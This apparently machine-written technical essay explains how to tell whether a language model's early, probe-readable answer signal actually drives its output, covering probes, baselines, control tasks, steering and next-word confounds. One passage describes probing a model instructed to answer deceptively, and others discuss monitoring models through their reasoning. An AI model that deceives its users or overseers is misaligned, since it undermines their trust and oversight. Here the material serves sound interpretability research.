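# Telling a readable early answer from one that drives the outcome: controls for studies of evaluative signals in language models

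## Why predicting an answer early does not show what causes it

A large language model writes text one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. When a question calls for some thought, the model usually writes out its reasoning, called the chain of thought, before its answer. The model computes internal numbers to produce each token, and for about a decade researchers have trained small classifiers, called probes, to find out what information such numbers carry. A probe can often predict the model's final answer from numbers computed before the first word of reasoning.

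The probe's success has two possible explanations. The answer may be fixed from the start, so that the written reasoning has no effect on it, or the probe may have detected something that only correlates with the answer. The difference matters to anyone who monitors a model through its written reasoning or hopes to change its behaviour by intervening on its activations.

### Activations, positions and probes

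Current language models consist of a stack of layers, often several dozen. At every token position, the model keeps a vector of several thousand numbers, called the residual stream, which each layer reads from and adds to. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, define its value after a given layer as the token's input embedding (the vector with which the model starts) plus the output of every block up to that layer. An activation is the vector at one layer and one position, so "layer 20, last token of the prompt" identifies one vector that a researcher can record, alter or replace. Because the stream is a sum, whatever a layer adds stays there until a later layer cancels it, whether or not any later computation uses it.

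A linear probe multiplies each number in an activation by a weight and adds up the results to get a score. The simplest way to choose the weights is the difference of means. Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, put yes-or-no questions to five small models and recorded the activation at the last token before the reasoning, the colon in "Let's think step by step:". They sorted 500 training examples by the answer the model eventually gave, averaged the activations in each pile, and subtracted:

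w = μ₁ − μ₀

Here μ₁ is the average activation for "yes" and μ₀ is the average for "no". The vector w points from μ₀ to μ₁, and a new example scores high if its activation points the same way.

Probes are usually scored by AUROC, the chance that the probe ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.0. Suppose three "yes" examples score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and two "no" examples score 0.5 and 0.1. The probe orders five of the six yes-no pairs correctly, all but 0.4 against 0.5, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83.

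### Signals that track a judgement

Researchers can train a probe to detect any labelled property. An evaluative signal tracks a judgement, such as good or bad, acceptable or not, preferred or not, harmful or safe. *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the distinction with an ice cream, which a model might represent as good (evaluative) or as cold (descriptive).

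The clearest case is a moral verdict, such as a model's yes or no when a user asks whether it was acceptable to leave a friend's wedding early. One of Cox and colleagues' four tasks is of this kind. *Rule vs. Consequence* (2026) reports a direction for the polarity of moral judgements in the residual streams of three instruction-tuned models. This direction is almost uncorrelated with a second one for the style of moral reasoning.

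A model shows a task preference when it has to choose between two tasks, such as writing a limerick and tidying a spreadsheet. Gilg and colleagues collected such choices over a pool of 6,000 tasks, fitted a utility score for each task to these choices, and trained a probe to predict the score from the model's activation at the end of the task's text. On new tasks, the predictions correlated with the measured utilities at 0.87 in Gemma-3-27B and 0.94 in Qwen-3.5-122B.

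When a user asks how to forge a prescription, a probe can often predict the model's refusal before the reply begins.

All these judgements correlate with descriptive features of the input. Requests that a model refuses tend to mention crimes, and acts that it condemns tend to involve lies. On most test sets, a probe that detects the descriptive feature will look like one that detects the judgement.

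### Decodable, used, committed

*Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021), a survey of the method, gives the standard statement of the problem. A researcher trains a model on a task, freezes it, and then trains a separate classifier on its activations. Belinkov notes that the model's original task plays no part after the model is frozen. The classifier's accuracy therefore measures what information the activations contain, but does not show whether the model uses that information to produce its output.

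According to Belinkov, early researchers largely took the second point for granted. In 2015, they first used probes to look for grammatical properties in word vectors, and within a few years researchers were probing sentence encoders, translation systems and image classifiers in the same way. Some then began to intervene, with conflicting results. In 2018, Giulianelli and colleagues used a probe to adjust a language model's internal states and found that the model handled sentences testing subject–verb agreement better, which suggested that the probe had found something the model uses. In 2021, Elazar and colleagues deleted properties that probes had identified and found that deleting a property the probe predicted accurately did not necessarily reduce performance much.

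Studies of early prediction involve at least three separate claims, none of which implies another. *Decodability* is how well a probe predicts the label on examples it was not trained on. *Causal use* means that the model's later computation depends on the signal, so that changing the signal changes the outcome. *Commitment* means that what the model writes after a given point rarely changes the outcome.

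Information can be easy to decode from a model's activations even where changing those activations does not affect its output. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, found this in an image transformer trained to count objects. They tested whether the model used an activation by activation patching, which copies an activation from one run into another and measures how the output changes. In the final layers, a probe could read the total count from the activations of image regions containing an object with over 90% accuracy, yet patching those activations had no effect. In the middle layers, the probe recovered the count poorly from the same regions, but patching their activations changed the model's answer. The result most relevant to early readouts is for the summary token, from which the model makes its prediction. A probe could read the count from this token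 with over 90% accuracy by the middle layers, but patching it changed the answer only in the last layers. The study used one small model and synthetic images of squares and rectangles, so it shows that decodability and use can differ, but not how often they do in language models.

High decodability across a set of prompts does not show that any particular run is committed to its answer from a given point on. Suppose half the prompts in a test set lead to "yes" in 80% of runs and the other half in 20%, and a probe can tell perfectly which kind of prompt it has. The probe then ranks a random "yes" run above a random "no" run with probability 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. Adding half the 0.32 probability of a tie gives an AUROC of 0.80. That is a respectable score, but on every prompt one run in five still ends with the less common answer.

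On a task about spotting anachronisms, Cox and colleagues' probes predicted the answers almost perfectly, with an AUROC of about 0.99 or better in all five models. When the researchers replaced the model's reasoning with an argument for the wrong answer, more than half of the previously correct answers flipped in every model. This shows that an answer could still change after the probe could read it, though not that it was likely to, because a planted argument is harsher than anything the model would ordinarily write.

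Conversely, a model's internal state can determine its answer even when a linear probe detects no signal. Suppose two internal numbers, a and b, are each 1 or −1, and the answer is "yes" when they match and "no" otherwise. The "yes" states, (1, 1) and (−1, −1), average to (0, 0), and so do the "no" states, (1, −1) and (−1, 1), so the difference of means is zero.

Whether a model uses a signal and whether its answer is already settled are also separate questions. A signal can make the model more likely to answer "acceptable" without settling the answer, because the model may weigh other considerations in its later reasoning and change its answer in, say, a third of runs. The answer can also be settled by one part of the activation while the signal under study is in another part that later computation doesn't use.

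### What else could explain a successful early probe

A probe that reads activations at the end of the prompt might separate requests the model will refuse from requests it will answer. Researchers might hope that the probe has found an internal judgement of harm, which later layers turn into a refusal. The evidence for this kind of explanation is sometimes fairly strong. For example, the preference probe of Gilg and colleagues predicts a model's choices and shifts when a change of prompt shifts the model's preferences. Pushing activations along the probe's direction also changes what the model chooses. Even in this case, the push has the most effect at layer 23, whereas the probe generalises best at layer 32.

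The prompt may instead cause both the signal and the refusal through separate pathways. For example, the word "forge" could produce a genuine harm signal and independently trigger a learned pattern of refusing. The signal would then predict the refusal very well without contributing to it.

A similar problem arises when the model computes the judgement that matters but also stores a copy that no later step uses. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, showed that a network can readily keep information it doesn't need. They trained sentence encoders to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using only past-tense sentences so that tense couldn't help. A probe still recovered tense from one encoder with 83% accuracy, where guessing gives 50%, and it did no better on an encoder trained on ordinary sentences. Much of the information came from the pretrained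 word vectors, since accuracy fell to 61% when the same type of encoder started from random ones. These networks predate today's language models, but the concern still applies, because pretraining gives a language model far more information than any one question requires.

Redundancy produces the opposite mistake, in which a signal that contributes to the refusal appears not to. If other routes carry the same information, deleting the signal can have no visible effect because those routes are enough to produce the refusal. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, note that some components are also inactive in normal operation and take over only when an experimenter disturbs another component.

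Finally, the probe may be detecting something that correlates with the answer in the data but isn't a judgement. This could be the topic of the prompt or the word the model is about to write. *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (Han, Kim and Jeon, 2026) separates that word from the final answer.

In an idealised case these explanations predict different things:

| Explanation | Deleting the signal | Altering the prompt |
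| --- | --- | --- |
| The signal drives the answer | Answer changes | Signal and answer move together |
| The prompt causes both | Answer stays | They separate if the change touches only one route |
| Unused copy | Answer stays | Signal and answer move together |
| One of several redundant routes | Answer stays until the other routes go too | Signal and answer move together |
| The probe reads something else | Answer usually stays | They separate once the coincidence breaks |

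Deleting the signal leaves the answer unchanged in four out of five rows, so a null result rules out very little. A signal that changes with the answer when the prompt is altered is better evidence of causation, but a copy that the model never uses would change in the same way.

### A model with two numbers

Even if pushing the activation along the probe's direction flips the answer, the model may not normally use the signal the probe reads. A model with two internal numbers is enough to show why.

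The two numbers are e, which is 1 or −1, and s, which always copies e. The answer is "yes" if e is positive and "no" if it is negative. Nothing uses s, but a probe on s alone still predicts the answer with an AUROC of 1.0. The difference of means is (1, 1) − (−1, −1) = (2, 2), so a researcher would extract the direction (1, 1), which weights e and s equally even though only e affects the answer. The possible interventions on a "yes" state, (1, 1), have the following results.

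| Intervention | New state | Model's answer | Probe on s |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | (1, 1) | yes | yes |
| Delete s | (1, 0) | yes | undecided |
| Add −2 × (1, 1) | (−1, −1) | no | no |
| Add (0, −2) | (1, −1) | yes | no |
| Add (−2, 0) | (−1, 1) | no | yes |

The push along (1, 1) flips the answer, and all of its effect comes through e. The same push confined to s flips the probe's reading but does not change the answer. If a push along a probe direction changes the answer, it therefore shows that some part of the direction affects the answer, but not which part, and that may not be the part the probe was reading.

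A norm-matched control, which pushes equally hard in an unrelated direction, cannot show whether every part of a direction affects the answer. The push of −2 × (1, 1) has length 2.83. If the activation had a thousand numbers instead of two, a random push of that length would typically move e by about 0.09, far too little to take it from 1 to below zero. The control would therefore fail to flip the answer, and the researcher could rightly conclude that pushing along (1, 1) affects the answer more than pushing in a random direction. But one of the two components of (1, 1) would still have no effect on the answer.

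If the answer instead depends on the sign of e + s, then e and s are redundant. Deleting either one from (1, 1) leaves a sum of 1, so the answer does not change. But adding (0, −3) to (1, 1) makes the sum −1 and flips the answer, whereas in the original model no push on s has any effect, however large. A strong push on s can therefore help show whether s is an unused copy or a redundant cause, which deleting s cannot do. The drawback is that the push creates a state in which e and s disagree, which never happens when the model runs normally.

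Makelov and colleagues published a related model in which the intervention misleads in a stranger way. Their network takes an input x, sets three hidden numbers to (x, 0, x), and outputs twice the second number plus the third, which is just x. The output ignores the first number. The second would affect the output but is always zero. Patching along the direction (1, 1, 0), from a run with input −1 into a run with input 1, changes the hidden state to (0, −1, 1) and the output to −1, as if the patch had replaced the input. The patch uses the variation in the first number to change the second, which changes the output. It leaves the third number untouched, although that number alone determines the output in normal runs.

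Their remedy is to split the direction into the part that later computation can read and the part it cannot, and then to patch each separately. They tested this on a direction in one feed-forward layer of GPT-2 Small, using a task where the model must produce the correct one of two names. Patching the whole direction reduced the model's preference for the correct name by 47% on average. Patching only the readable part reduced it by 13.5%, and patching only the unreadable part had no effect. They regard directions in the residual stream, where most of the probes discussed above operate, as less prone to the illusion.

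How the researcher fits the probe also affects how much of the idle part it picks up. Suppose e varies in size from example to example while s records only the sign of e, so that s varies less within each class. The Fisher discriminant multiplies the difference of means by the inverse of the spread within each class, so it would put nearly all its weight on s, and a push along it would do almost nothing. The plain difference of means also includes e. Sadeghi and Becker compared a range of directions between these two extremes in three language models, holding the disturbance to unrelated text constant. For both truthfulness and sentiment, the direction that steered best was always nearer the difference of means than the direction that predicted best. An idle copy like s could produce this result, though their experiment does not establish that it did.

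In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) ran the closest equivalent to the two-number experiment in a real language model. They took a truth probe in Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, which was instructed to answer true-or-false questions deceptively, and split the probe's direction into features using a sparse autoencoder (a second network that breaks an activation into many separate features). They ranked the features once by their weight in the probe and once by how sensitive the model's answer is to them. The two top-100 lists shared 12 features. Deleting features that ranked high on both lists flipped between 13% and 27% of answers, depending on how many were deleted. Deleting features that were weighted heavily only in the probe flipped 6%, and deleting random features flipped 1%. The probe-only features mainly affected the probe's own reading, shifting it by 24%,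 compared with 5% for the shared features. On statements not used for the ranking, the gap in flipped answers was smaller, at 12% for shared features and 8.5% for probe-only ones, so the probe-only features are not as inert as s is in the toy model.

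## Baselines a probe has to beat

Even if a probe predicts refusals with 90% accuracy, a rule that doesn't use the model's activations might do just as well. Researchers check this by scoring simpler predictors on the same test examples. Each baseline can rule out one uninteresting explanation for the probe's success. But these comparisons don't change anything inside the model, so a probe that beats every baseline could still be reading a copy of the signal that the model doesn't use, like s in the two-number model.

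### Guessing, shuffled labels and untrained networks

The simplest baseline is to always predict the more common outcome, called the majority class. Mendi and Bent (2026), in *Why2Speak*, studied an assistant that decides at each point in a group conversation whether to speak or stay silent. Speaking is the right choice in roughly 13% of their examples, so a classifier that always predicts silence is right about 87% of the time. Balanced accuracy averages the accuracy on each outcome. This classifier gets 100% on silence and 0% on speaking, so its balanced accuracy is 50%, the same as guessing at random.

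For a shuffled-label baseline, the researcher randomly reassigns the training labels, trains the probe again and tests it on the true labels. A score well above chance points to a fault in the procedure, such as settings tuned on the test data. (To check for the opposite fault, a procedure too weak to find a real signal, researchers can plant a known signal and see whether the probe finds it.)

Beating shuffled labels shows that the activations are related to the outcome, but not where the information comes from. The probes in *From Encoding to Generation* (2026) classified descriptions into ten emotions. Guessing gives 10%, the shuffled-label probe got 10.6%, and the best probe, on layer 11, got 63.6%. However, a probe on the token embeddings, before any layer had processed them, got 54.5%. Embeddings identify the words without their context, so the layers above added only about nine points.

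A similar baseline is an untrained model with the same architecture but random weights, which mixes information between words without having learned how to. If a probe does better on the trained model, training made the information easier to read. The model may still not use it, as with the sentence encoders that kept tense although they didn't need it for their task.

### What the words alone predict

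A stronger baseline is a classifier that uses the whole prompt but no activations. The usual version, TF-IDF, counts the words in each prompt and gives rare words more weight than common ones. A simple regression then estimates how strongly each word predicts the outcome.

Classifiers that use only the words in a text can be surprisingly good. In *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026), they reached AUROCs of 0.90 to 0.98 on toxicity and jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training), where slurs and stock phrases reveal the label. On sentiment, activation probes did 13 points better. *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) tested detection of responses that tell users what they want to hear. Word counts came within 0.01 to 0.03 AUROC of the activation probe in Gemma-3-12B and 0.03 to 0.08 in Llama-3.1-8B.

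*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (Kazei, 2026) scores every probe by its gain over the best of four baselines, which use features like the question's wording, length and subject. The probes read the last token of a factual question and predict whether a model that fails to answer correctly will refuse or invent an answer. They beat the best baseline by 7.4 percentage points in Qwen3-1.7B and 16.3 in Gemma 2 2B. In Llama 3.2 3B the gain was 2.2 points, within the variation between test splits. For probes trained instead to predict whether Qwen's answer would be correct, the gain was at most 3 points, also within the noise. Those probes had apparently learned mostly which questions were hard.

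A weak text classifier makes the probe's gain look larger than it is, so the classifier should be trained on enough labelled examples. In *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, the toxicity classifier's AUROC rose from 0.84 with 500 labelled examples to 0.90 with about 5,000. The classifier should also be given all the text the activation could reflect, including any system prompt and, for a probe that reads after the reply has begun, the first token of the reply.

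Testing on new kinds of data can reveal a difference between a probe and a word-statistics classifier. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) trained both on synthetic conversations, and the classifier did significantly worse than the probe on other datasets.

If a probe beats a classifier based on word counts, the model's activations contain something word counts miss, but that information may still be in the text. In Kazei's experiments the model always writes its most likely next token, so the prompt determines the outcome, and a powerful enough text classifier, such as a second copy of the model, could match any probe. If the probe only ties with word counts, the model may still use the signal. For example, if the word "forge" triggers a refusal, word counts and activations may predict the refusal equally well, even though the word can only affect the output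 through the activations.

### A probe that reads only harmfulness

Suppose researchers send a model 500 harmful and 500 benign requests, and it refuses 450 of the harmful ones and 50 of the benign ones. It refuses half of all requests, so guessing the majority class gives 50% accuracy. A probe that detects only harmfulness and predicts refusal for every harmful request is right on 450 requests in each group, or 90% overall.

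| Requests | Refused | Answered | Probe predicts | Accuracy on refused | Accuracy on answered | Balanced accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 500 harmful | 450 | 50 | always refuse | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| 500 benign | 50 | 450 | always answer | 0% | 100% | 50% |

Suppose a model refuses 90% of harmful requests and 10% of benign ones. A probe that detects only whether a request is harmful would predict refusals with 90% accuracy in each group, even though it cannot tell which requests within either group the model will refuse. Researchers should therefore score a refusal probe separately on harmful and benign requests, using balanced accuracy or AUROC. They should also report how much its overall score exceeds that of a probe trained to detect harmfulness.

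A probe's gain over the harmfulness baseline is easier to interpret alongside its balanced accuracy within the harmful and harmless groups. Suppose a harmfulness probe predicts the outcome correctly for 900 of 1,000 requests, and a second probe does so for 940. The second probe's accuracy is 44 points above guessing but only 4 above the harmfulness probe's. It might be right on 60 of the 100 exceptions that the harmfulness probe gets wrong, and wrong on 20 of the other 900 requests. If the errors divide evenly between the two groups, the second probe's balanced accuracy within each is the average of 60% and 97.8%, or about 79%. A gain of 4 points can therefore reflect a substantial ability to predict the exceptions.

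Subtracting one score from another can also miss information. Suppose harmfulness predicts refusal with 80% accuracy, and an activation that reflects only the user's tone does equally well. The gain is zero, even though knowing the tone might improve a prediction based on harmfulness. *Conditional probing* (2021) avoids this by training two probes that both receive the correlate, B. One also receives the activation, h, and the other receives zeros in its place. The difference in their losses estimates

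I(h → Y | B) = H(Y | B) − H(Y | B, h)

where H is the uncertainty about the outcome, Y, that remains for the best probe of the chosen type. Because both probes have B, the activation gets no credit for repeating it.

*LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (2025) found that activations at the end of the user's instruction cluster by whether the request is harmful, while activations in the template tokens that follow cluster by whether the model refuses. The two groupings are not always strongly correlated, so moving a probe a few tokens may change which of the two it measures.

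Studies also need to control for other correlates of the outcome. In Kazei's data, all 147 of Qwen's refusals were to questions about events after its training data ended. Kazei also trained a probe only on questions about such events, so that it couldn't succeed by detecting recency.

However, scoring within groups can hide a cause. Even if the model refuses the 450 harmful requests because it represents them as harmful, the harmfulness signal still scores 50% within each group. The within-group score shows whether a probe detects anything about refusal beyond harmfulness. Researchers need interventions to test whether the harmfulness signal itself drives refusals.

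### Control tasks and selectivity

A flexible probe can also do well by learning the task itself, with little help from the representation. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) measures how much a probe can learn this way. Its probes were trained on representations from ELMo, an early language model, to label each word's part of speech using 45 tags. The control task gave each distinct word a random tag, which it kept wherever it appeared, so "cat" might always be an adverb. These tags follow no linguistic rule, so the probe has to memorise them word by word. Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

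| Probe | Activations | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Linear | ELMo, first layer | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer | ELMo, first layer | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Linear | ELMo, second layer | 96.6% | 65.2% | 31.4 |
| Linear | Untrained network on ELMo's word vectors | 96.3% | 75.7% | 20.6 |

The two probes on the first layer are almost equally accurate, but the one with a hidden layer can memorise nearly any labelling of words, so its 97.3% accuracy is weaker evidence about ELMo. Reducing its hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 raised selectivity to 16.6 with almost no loss of accuracy. Dropout, the most popular way to restrain a probe, did not reliably improve selectivity.

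Probes on ELMo's second layer are barely more accurate than probes on an untrained network with random weights, but they are much more selective. Hewitt and Liang suggest that probes on the untrained network rely more on identifying individual words, which is harder to do from ELMo's second layer.

Two papers criticise control tasks. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that a control task gives each word the same tag everywhere, so the best solution is pure memorisation. In the real task, a word like "love" can be a noun or a verb, so the two tasks differ in more than the randomness of the control's tags. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions whether control accuracy measures the probe alone, since a representation that identifies each word makes the random tags easier to learn. Its own method scored 74.5% on a control task, which would make it the least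 selective method in the comparison, but the paper's other tests suggested the opposite.

Random tags for words don't suit a probe that makes one prediction per prompt, but shuffled labels can serve the same purpose. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict whether patching in an activation from a chain of thought would succeed. Patches from early positions succeed more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting position. The paper controlled for this by training other probes on labels shuffled among activations at the same position. The real probes beat these control probes by an average of 0.28 AUROC in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.26 in Qwen 2.5 7B.

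In the refusal example, the equivalent is to shuffle the refusal labels separately within the harmful and benign groups. A probe trained on the shuffled labels can still learn that harmful requests are usually refused, so it will get about 90%. Selectivity is then roughly the gain over the harmfulness probe. Both measure how specific the readout is, but a highly selective probe can still be reading information the model never uses.

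### Counting the effort a probe needs

*Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (Voita and Titov, 2020) replaces accuracy with a measure that includes how hard the label is to learn. In its setup, Alice has the activations and the labels, Bob has only the activations, and Alice wants to send Bob the labels in as few bits as possible. If they share a probe that gives the correct label a probability p, sending that label takes −log₂ p bits. This is close to zero when the probe confidently predicts the correct label, and one bit when it splits its probability evenly between two labels.

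Bob doesn't start with a trained probe, so the code must also account for the cost of the probe. In the online version, Alice sends a first block of labels without any prediction. Both then train the same probe on that block, use it to encode the next one, retrain on everything sent so far, and continue. The total length is

L = t₁ log₂ K − Σᵢ log₂ pᵢ(next block of labels | activations)

where t₁ is the number of labels in the first block, K is the number of classes, and pᵢ comes from the probe trained on the first i blocks.

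Suppose there are 1,000 yes-or-no labels to encode. Each takes 1 bit while the probe has learned nothing useful, and 0.152 bits once the probe gives the correct label a probability of 0.9. If the probe goes straight from the first level to the second after 100 examples, the total is 100 + 900 × 0.152, or about 237 bits. If it needs 500 examples, the total is 500 + 500 × 0.152 = 576 bits. The final probes are equally accurate, but the property that takes 500 examples to learn is much harder to extract. Voita and Titov's other version, the variational code, directly counts the bits needed to encode the probe's weights, and less precise weights need fewer bits.

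They tested both codes on Hewitt and Liang's tasks. At ELMo's embedding layer, the probe was more accurate on the random tags (96.3%) than on the real ones (93.7%), so selectivity was negative. With the variational code, however, the random tags took 267 kilobits and the real ones 163. Across ten probe designs at this layer, accuracy was higher on the random tags in eight, but description length was shorter for the real tags in all ten. Description length also separated trained from untrained networks more clearly than accuracy did. For parts of speech, first-layer accuracy was 97.8% for the trained network and 95.7% for the untrained one, while the codes were 209 and 273 kilobits.

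A short code shows that a label has a simple and strong relation to the activations, but not that the model uses that relation. In the two-number model, the answer would take as few bits to send using the idle copy s as using e, which determines the answer.

### Preferences across tasks and personas

Gilg and colleagues confronted the problem of correlates in their study of persona-dependent preferences. If a model likes mathematics, a probe could predict its choices using only the activations that represent "this is a maths problem".

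The researchers fitted each task's utility, μ, to make the model's choices between pairs of tasks, shown in random order, as likely as possible. *Models have linear representations of what tasks they like*, an earlier report from the same project, gives the formula:

P(A chosen over B) = Φ(μ_A − μ_B)

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Two tasks with equal utilities each win half the time, and a task whose utility is higher by 1 wins about 84% of the time.

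The probe predicts a task's utility as w·x + b, where x is the activation at the token that ends the user's turn. Each Gemma activation has 5,376 numbers and the researchers trained on 4,000 tasks, so an ordinary regression could fit the training data perfectly and learn nothing general. They used ridge regression, which penalizes large weights, and set the strength of the penalty using another 1,000 tasks. They tested the probe on the final 1,000 tasks, with utilities from a separate run of choices.

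The content baseline was a second linear probe, trained on the output of Qwen3-Embedding-8B, a model that turns text into vectors. Both preference probes beat it. When each of 14 topics was left out of training in turn and used for testing, the preference probes' correlation with measured utilities fell from 0.87 to 0.83 in Gemma and from 0.94 to 0.87 in Qwen, but their lead over the baseline widened.

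The choice of baseline matters a great deal in the earlier report. Its smaller sentence encoder reached a correlation of only 0.35 on held-out topics, against 0.82 for the probe. But a probe on Gemma before instruction training, when it was not yet an assistant with settled preferences, reached 0.63. Much of what predicts the assistant's preferences is therefore already present after pretraining, whether as descriptive features or as something more evaluative.

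Task content alone cannot explain a score that changes while the task stays the same. When the researchers added prompts such as "you adore cheese", changes in the probe's scores on cheese-related tasks correlated with changes in the model's choices at about 0.95. They also gave Gemma an evil persona and had the probe score conversations in which the assistant carried out a harmful or benign request. The probe normally scored harmful conversations 4.52 lower than benign ones, but under the evil persona it scored them 1.15 higher, while the text encoder still scored them lower. This result is only suggestive, because the clean reversal occurred only in Gemma and only at the end of the assistant's reply. The encoder also reversed in another test, when a prompt told the model to lie, so it isn't a purely descriptive baseline.

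To test transfer between personas, the researchers compared the probe with a baseline that assumes each persona shares the default assistant's preferences. For the evil persona, this baseline correlates with the persona's utilities at −0.15, while the assistant's probe correlates with them at +0.24, which is weak but has the right sign. Among seven personas, all 42 pairings of one persona's probe with another's activations beat the corresponding baseline. But transfer largely failed when the researchers trained a sadistic persona into Qwen's weights, with correlations of −0.10 and +0.05 in the two directions.

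The steering test checks whether the preference direction affects choices, which no baseline can do. The researchers added the direction to the tokens of one task and subtracted it from the tokens of the other. As the steering strength rose from −6% to +6% of the average activation norm, Gemma's probability of choosing the first task rose from about 0.01 to 0.99. Random directions of the same size had no effect. In a pilot with ten pairs, the same method barely changed Qwen's choices, even though Qwen's probe predicted utilities slightly better than Gemma's.

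Steering peaks at layer 23 and the probe at layer 32 partly because steering acts on the tasks' own tokens, while the probe reads a later token. Gilg and colleagues also copied the activation at that later token from a run with the tasks in the opposite order. This rarely changed the choice up to layer 24, flipped more than half of choices at layers 28 to 34, and had almost no effect from layer 35, although the preference remains readable well beyond that layer. They tentatively conclude that the model forms its choice from the task tokens, stores it at the end of the turn, and has finished using it by layer 35.

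A researcher who steers only at the layer where the probe is most accurate could miss most of the effect. Steering at layer 23 is also limited evidence about layer 32, because it used a probe trained at layer 23, and the probe directions become similar across layers only from about layer 26. The evidence that the model uses what is stored at layer 32 comes from copying entire activations, which contain much more than the probe's direction.

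### Duplicates and searches over layers

All these comparisons require new test examples. If a dataset contains one question about forging a prescription for a painkiller and another about forging one for a sedative, a random split may put one in training and the other in the test set, and the probe can then succeed by recognising the question. Keeping each group of near-duplicates, including paraphrases, on one side of the split prevents this. Testing on a separately collected dataset is stricter. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) trained probes and text classifiers on 450 prompts from one safety benchmark and tested both on 2,474 prompts from elsewhere.

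Interventions also need separate data for selection and testing. Gilg and colleagues chose layer 23 using 50 pairs of tasks and measured the steering effect on 150 others, but 38 of those contained a task from the first set. The overlap probably matters little, because even if steering had worked perfectly on all 38 pairs, the other 112 would still need to average about 0.987 for the overall average to reach 0.99. Gilg and colleagues also chose the 6% limit after seeing the results, and they describe the steering range as exploratory.

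Reporting a probe's best layer inflates its score even when the train-test split is clean. Suppose a probe has no signal and the test set has 100 examples, half of each outcome. Its accuracy at any one layer varies around 50% with a standard deviation of 5 points. If 29 layers gave independent results, the best would average about 60%. Results from real layers are correlated, so the inflation is smaller, but Kazei warns that gains of a couple of points may come from choosing the best of 29 layers.

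A researcher can correct for picking the best of many layers by choosing the layer on validation data and scoring it once on the test set. Another option is to shuffle the labels many times, repeat the whole search each time, and compare the real best score with the best scores from the shuffled data. If the labels correlate with a known property, such as harmfulness, the researcher should shuffle them only among examples that match on that property. Otherwise, a probe that detects only harmfulness would easily beat the shuffled scores.

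## Whether the probe reads the final answer or the next word

A probe can beat all of these baselines and still be misinterpreted, because it may detect the model's next word rather than its final answer. When a model weighs several candidate answers, it names them, and the activation just before each name must carry the information needed to produce it. Suppose a user asks whether it was acceptable to leave a friend's wedding early. The model might write that some people would call this "unacceptable" before concluding that it was "acceptable". The activation just before "unacceptable" must contain that word in some form, whatever the final verdict. Just before "acceptable", the next word is also the verdict, so a probe trained on verdicts can score well there by detecting only the next word.

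A probe that seems to read the final answer may instead be reading the imminent mention, which is the candidate the model is about to write. Shuffling the labels doesn't expose this problem, because the probe has found something real in the activations. Counting words doesn't expose it either, because the word is not yet in the text. A researcher has to look at positions where the imminent mention and the final answer differ, and train one probe to predict the imminent mention and another to predict the final answer.

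### Two targets at the same position

Han and colleagues call this method emission-controlled dual-target probing. Their main task, DecisionDepth, uses synthetic puzzles in which the model works through rules to pick one of several candidates. Each candidate appears once in the puzzle, in the same role and at a random position, so surface features don't reveal the answer. Qwen3.5-4B solved 98.7% of 1,040 puzzles when it wrote out its reasoning, compared with 18% expected from guessing.

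In each correct solution, the researchers found the first place where the reasoning names a wrong candidate, and kept it only if the reasoning had not yet named the right one. They recorded the activation at the token just before that name. They then trained one probe to predict M, the candidate about to be named, and another to predict F, the final answer. Both probes have the same design and give each candidate k a score

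s_k = (Ux) · (Va_k)

where x is the activation, a_k is the model's own vector for the candidate, and U and V are learned matrices that reduce each vector to four numbers. A candidate scores high if its four numbers line up with those of the activation. The whole probe has 20,480 weights, which limits how much it can memorise.

The two targets need different chance levels. With five candidates, a random guess at the final answer is right one time in five. But the next mention is always a wrong candidate at these positions, so a probe that had only learned to avoid the right answer would be choosing among four, and would be right one time in four. The researchers therefore credit each probe only with its accuracy above its own chance level, and define the emission gap as

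gap = [accuracy on M − average of 1/(K − 1)] − [accuracy on F − average of 1/K]

where K is the number of candidates in a puzzle. For Qwen3.5-4B, the next-mention probe was right 96.6% of the time against a chance level of 23.4%, and the final-answer probe 22.1% of the time against 18.6%. The gap is (96.6 − 23.4) − (22.1 − 18.6) = 73.2 − 3.5, or about 70 points. So just before the model names a wrong candidate, a probe can tell almost perfectly which name is coming and can barely tell what the model will conclude.

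| Model and task | Positions | Next mention (chance) | Final answer (chance) | Gap in points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3.5-4B, DecisionDepth | 353, before the answer is named | 96.6% (23.4%) | 22.1% (18.6%) | 69.6 |
| Qwen3.5-4B, DecisionDepth | 883, including later ones | 77.6% (23.6%) | 23.2% (18.7%) | 51.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, DecisionDepth | 308, before the answer is named | 86.7% (24.4%) | 24.0% (19.2%) | 57.5 |
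| Qwen3.5-4B, BIG-Bench Hard | 379, including later ones | 70.5% (21.1%) | 16.6% (17.3%) | 51.1 |

Each figure is a median over three trainings of the probe, so the gaps differ slightly from those found by subtracting the accuracies. The researchers took logic puzzles about ordering five or seven objects from BIG-Bench Hard, a public collection of difficult tasks. Only 61 solutions to these puzzles had a suitable position before the answer was named, too few under the researchers' own rules, so the BIG-Bench Hard row includes positions where the text may already contain the answer.

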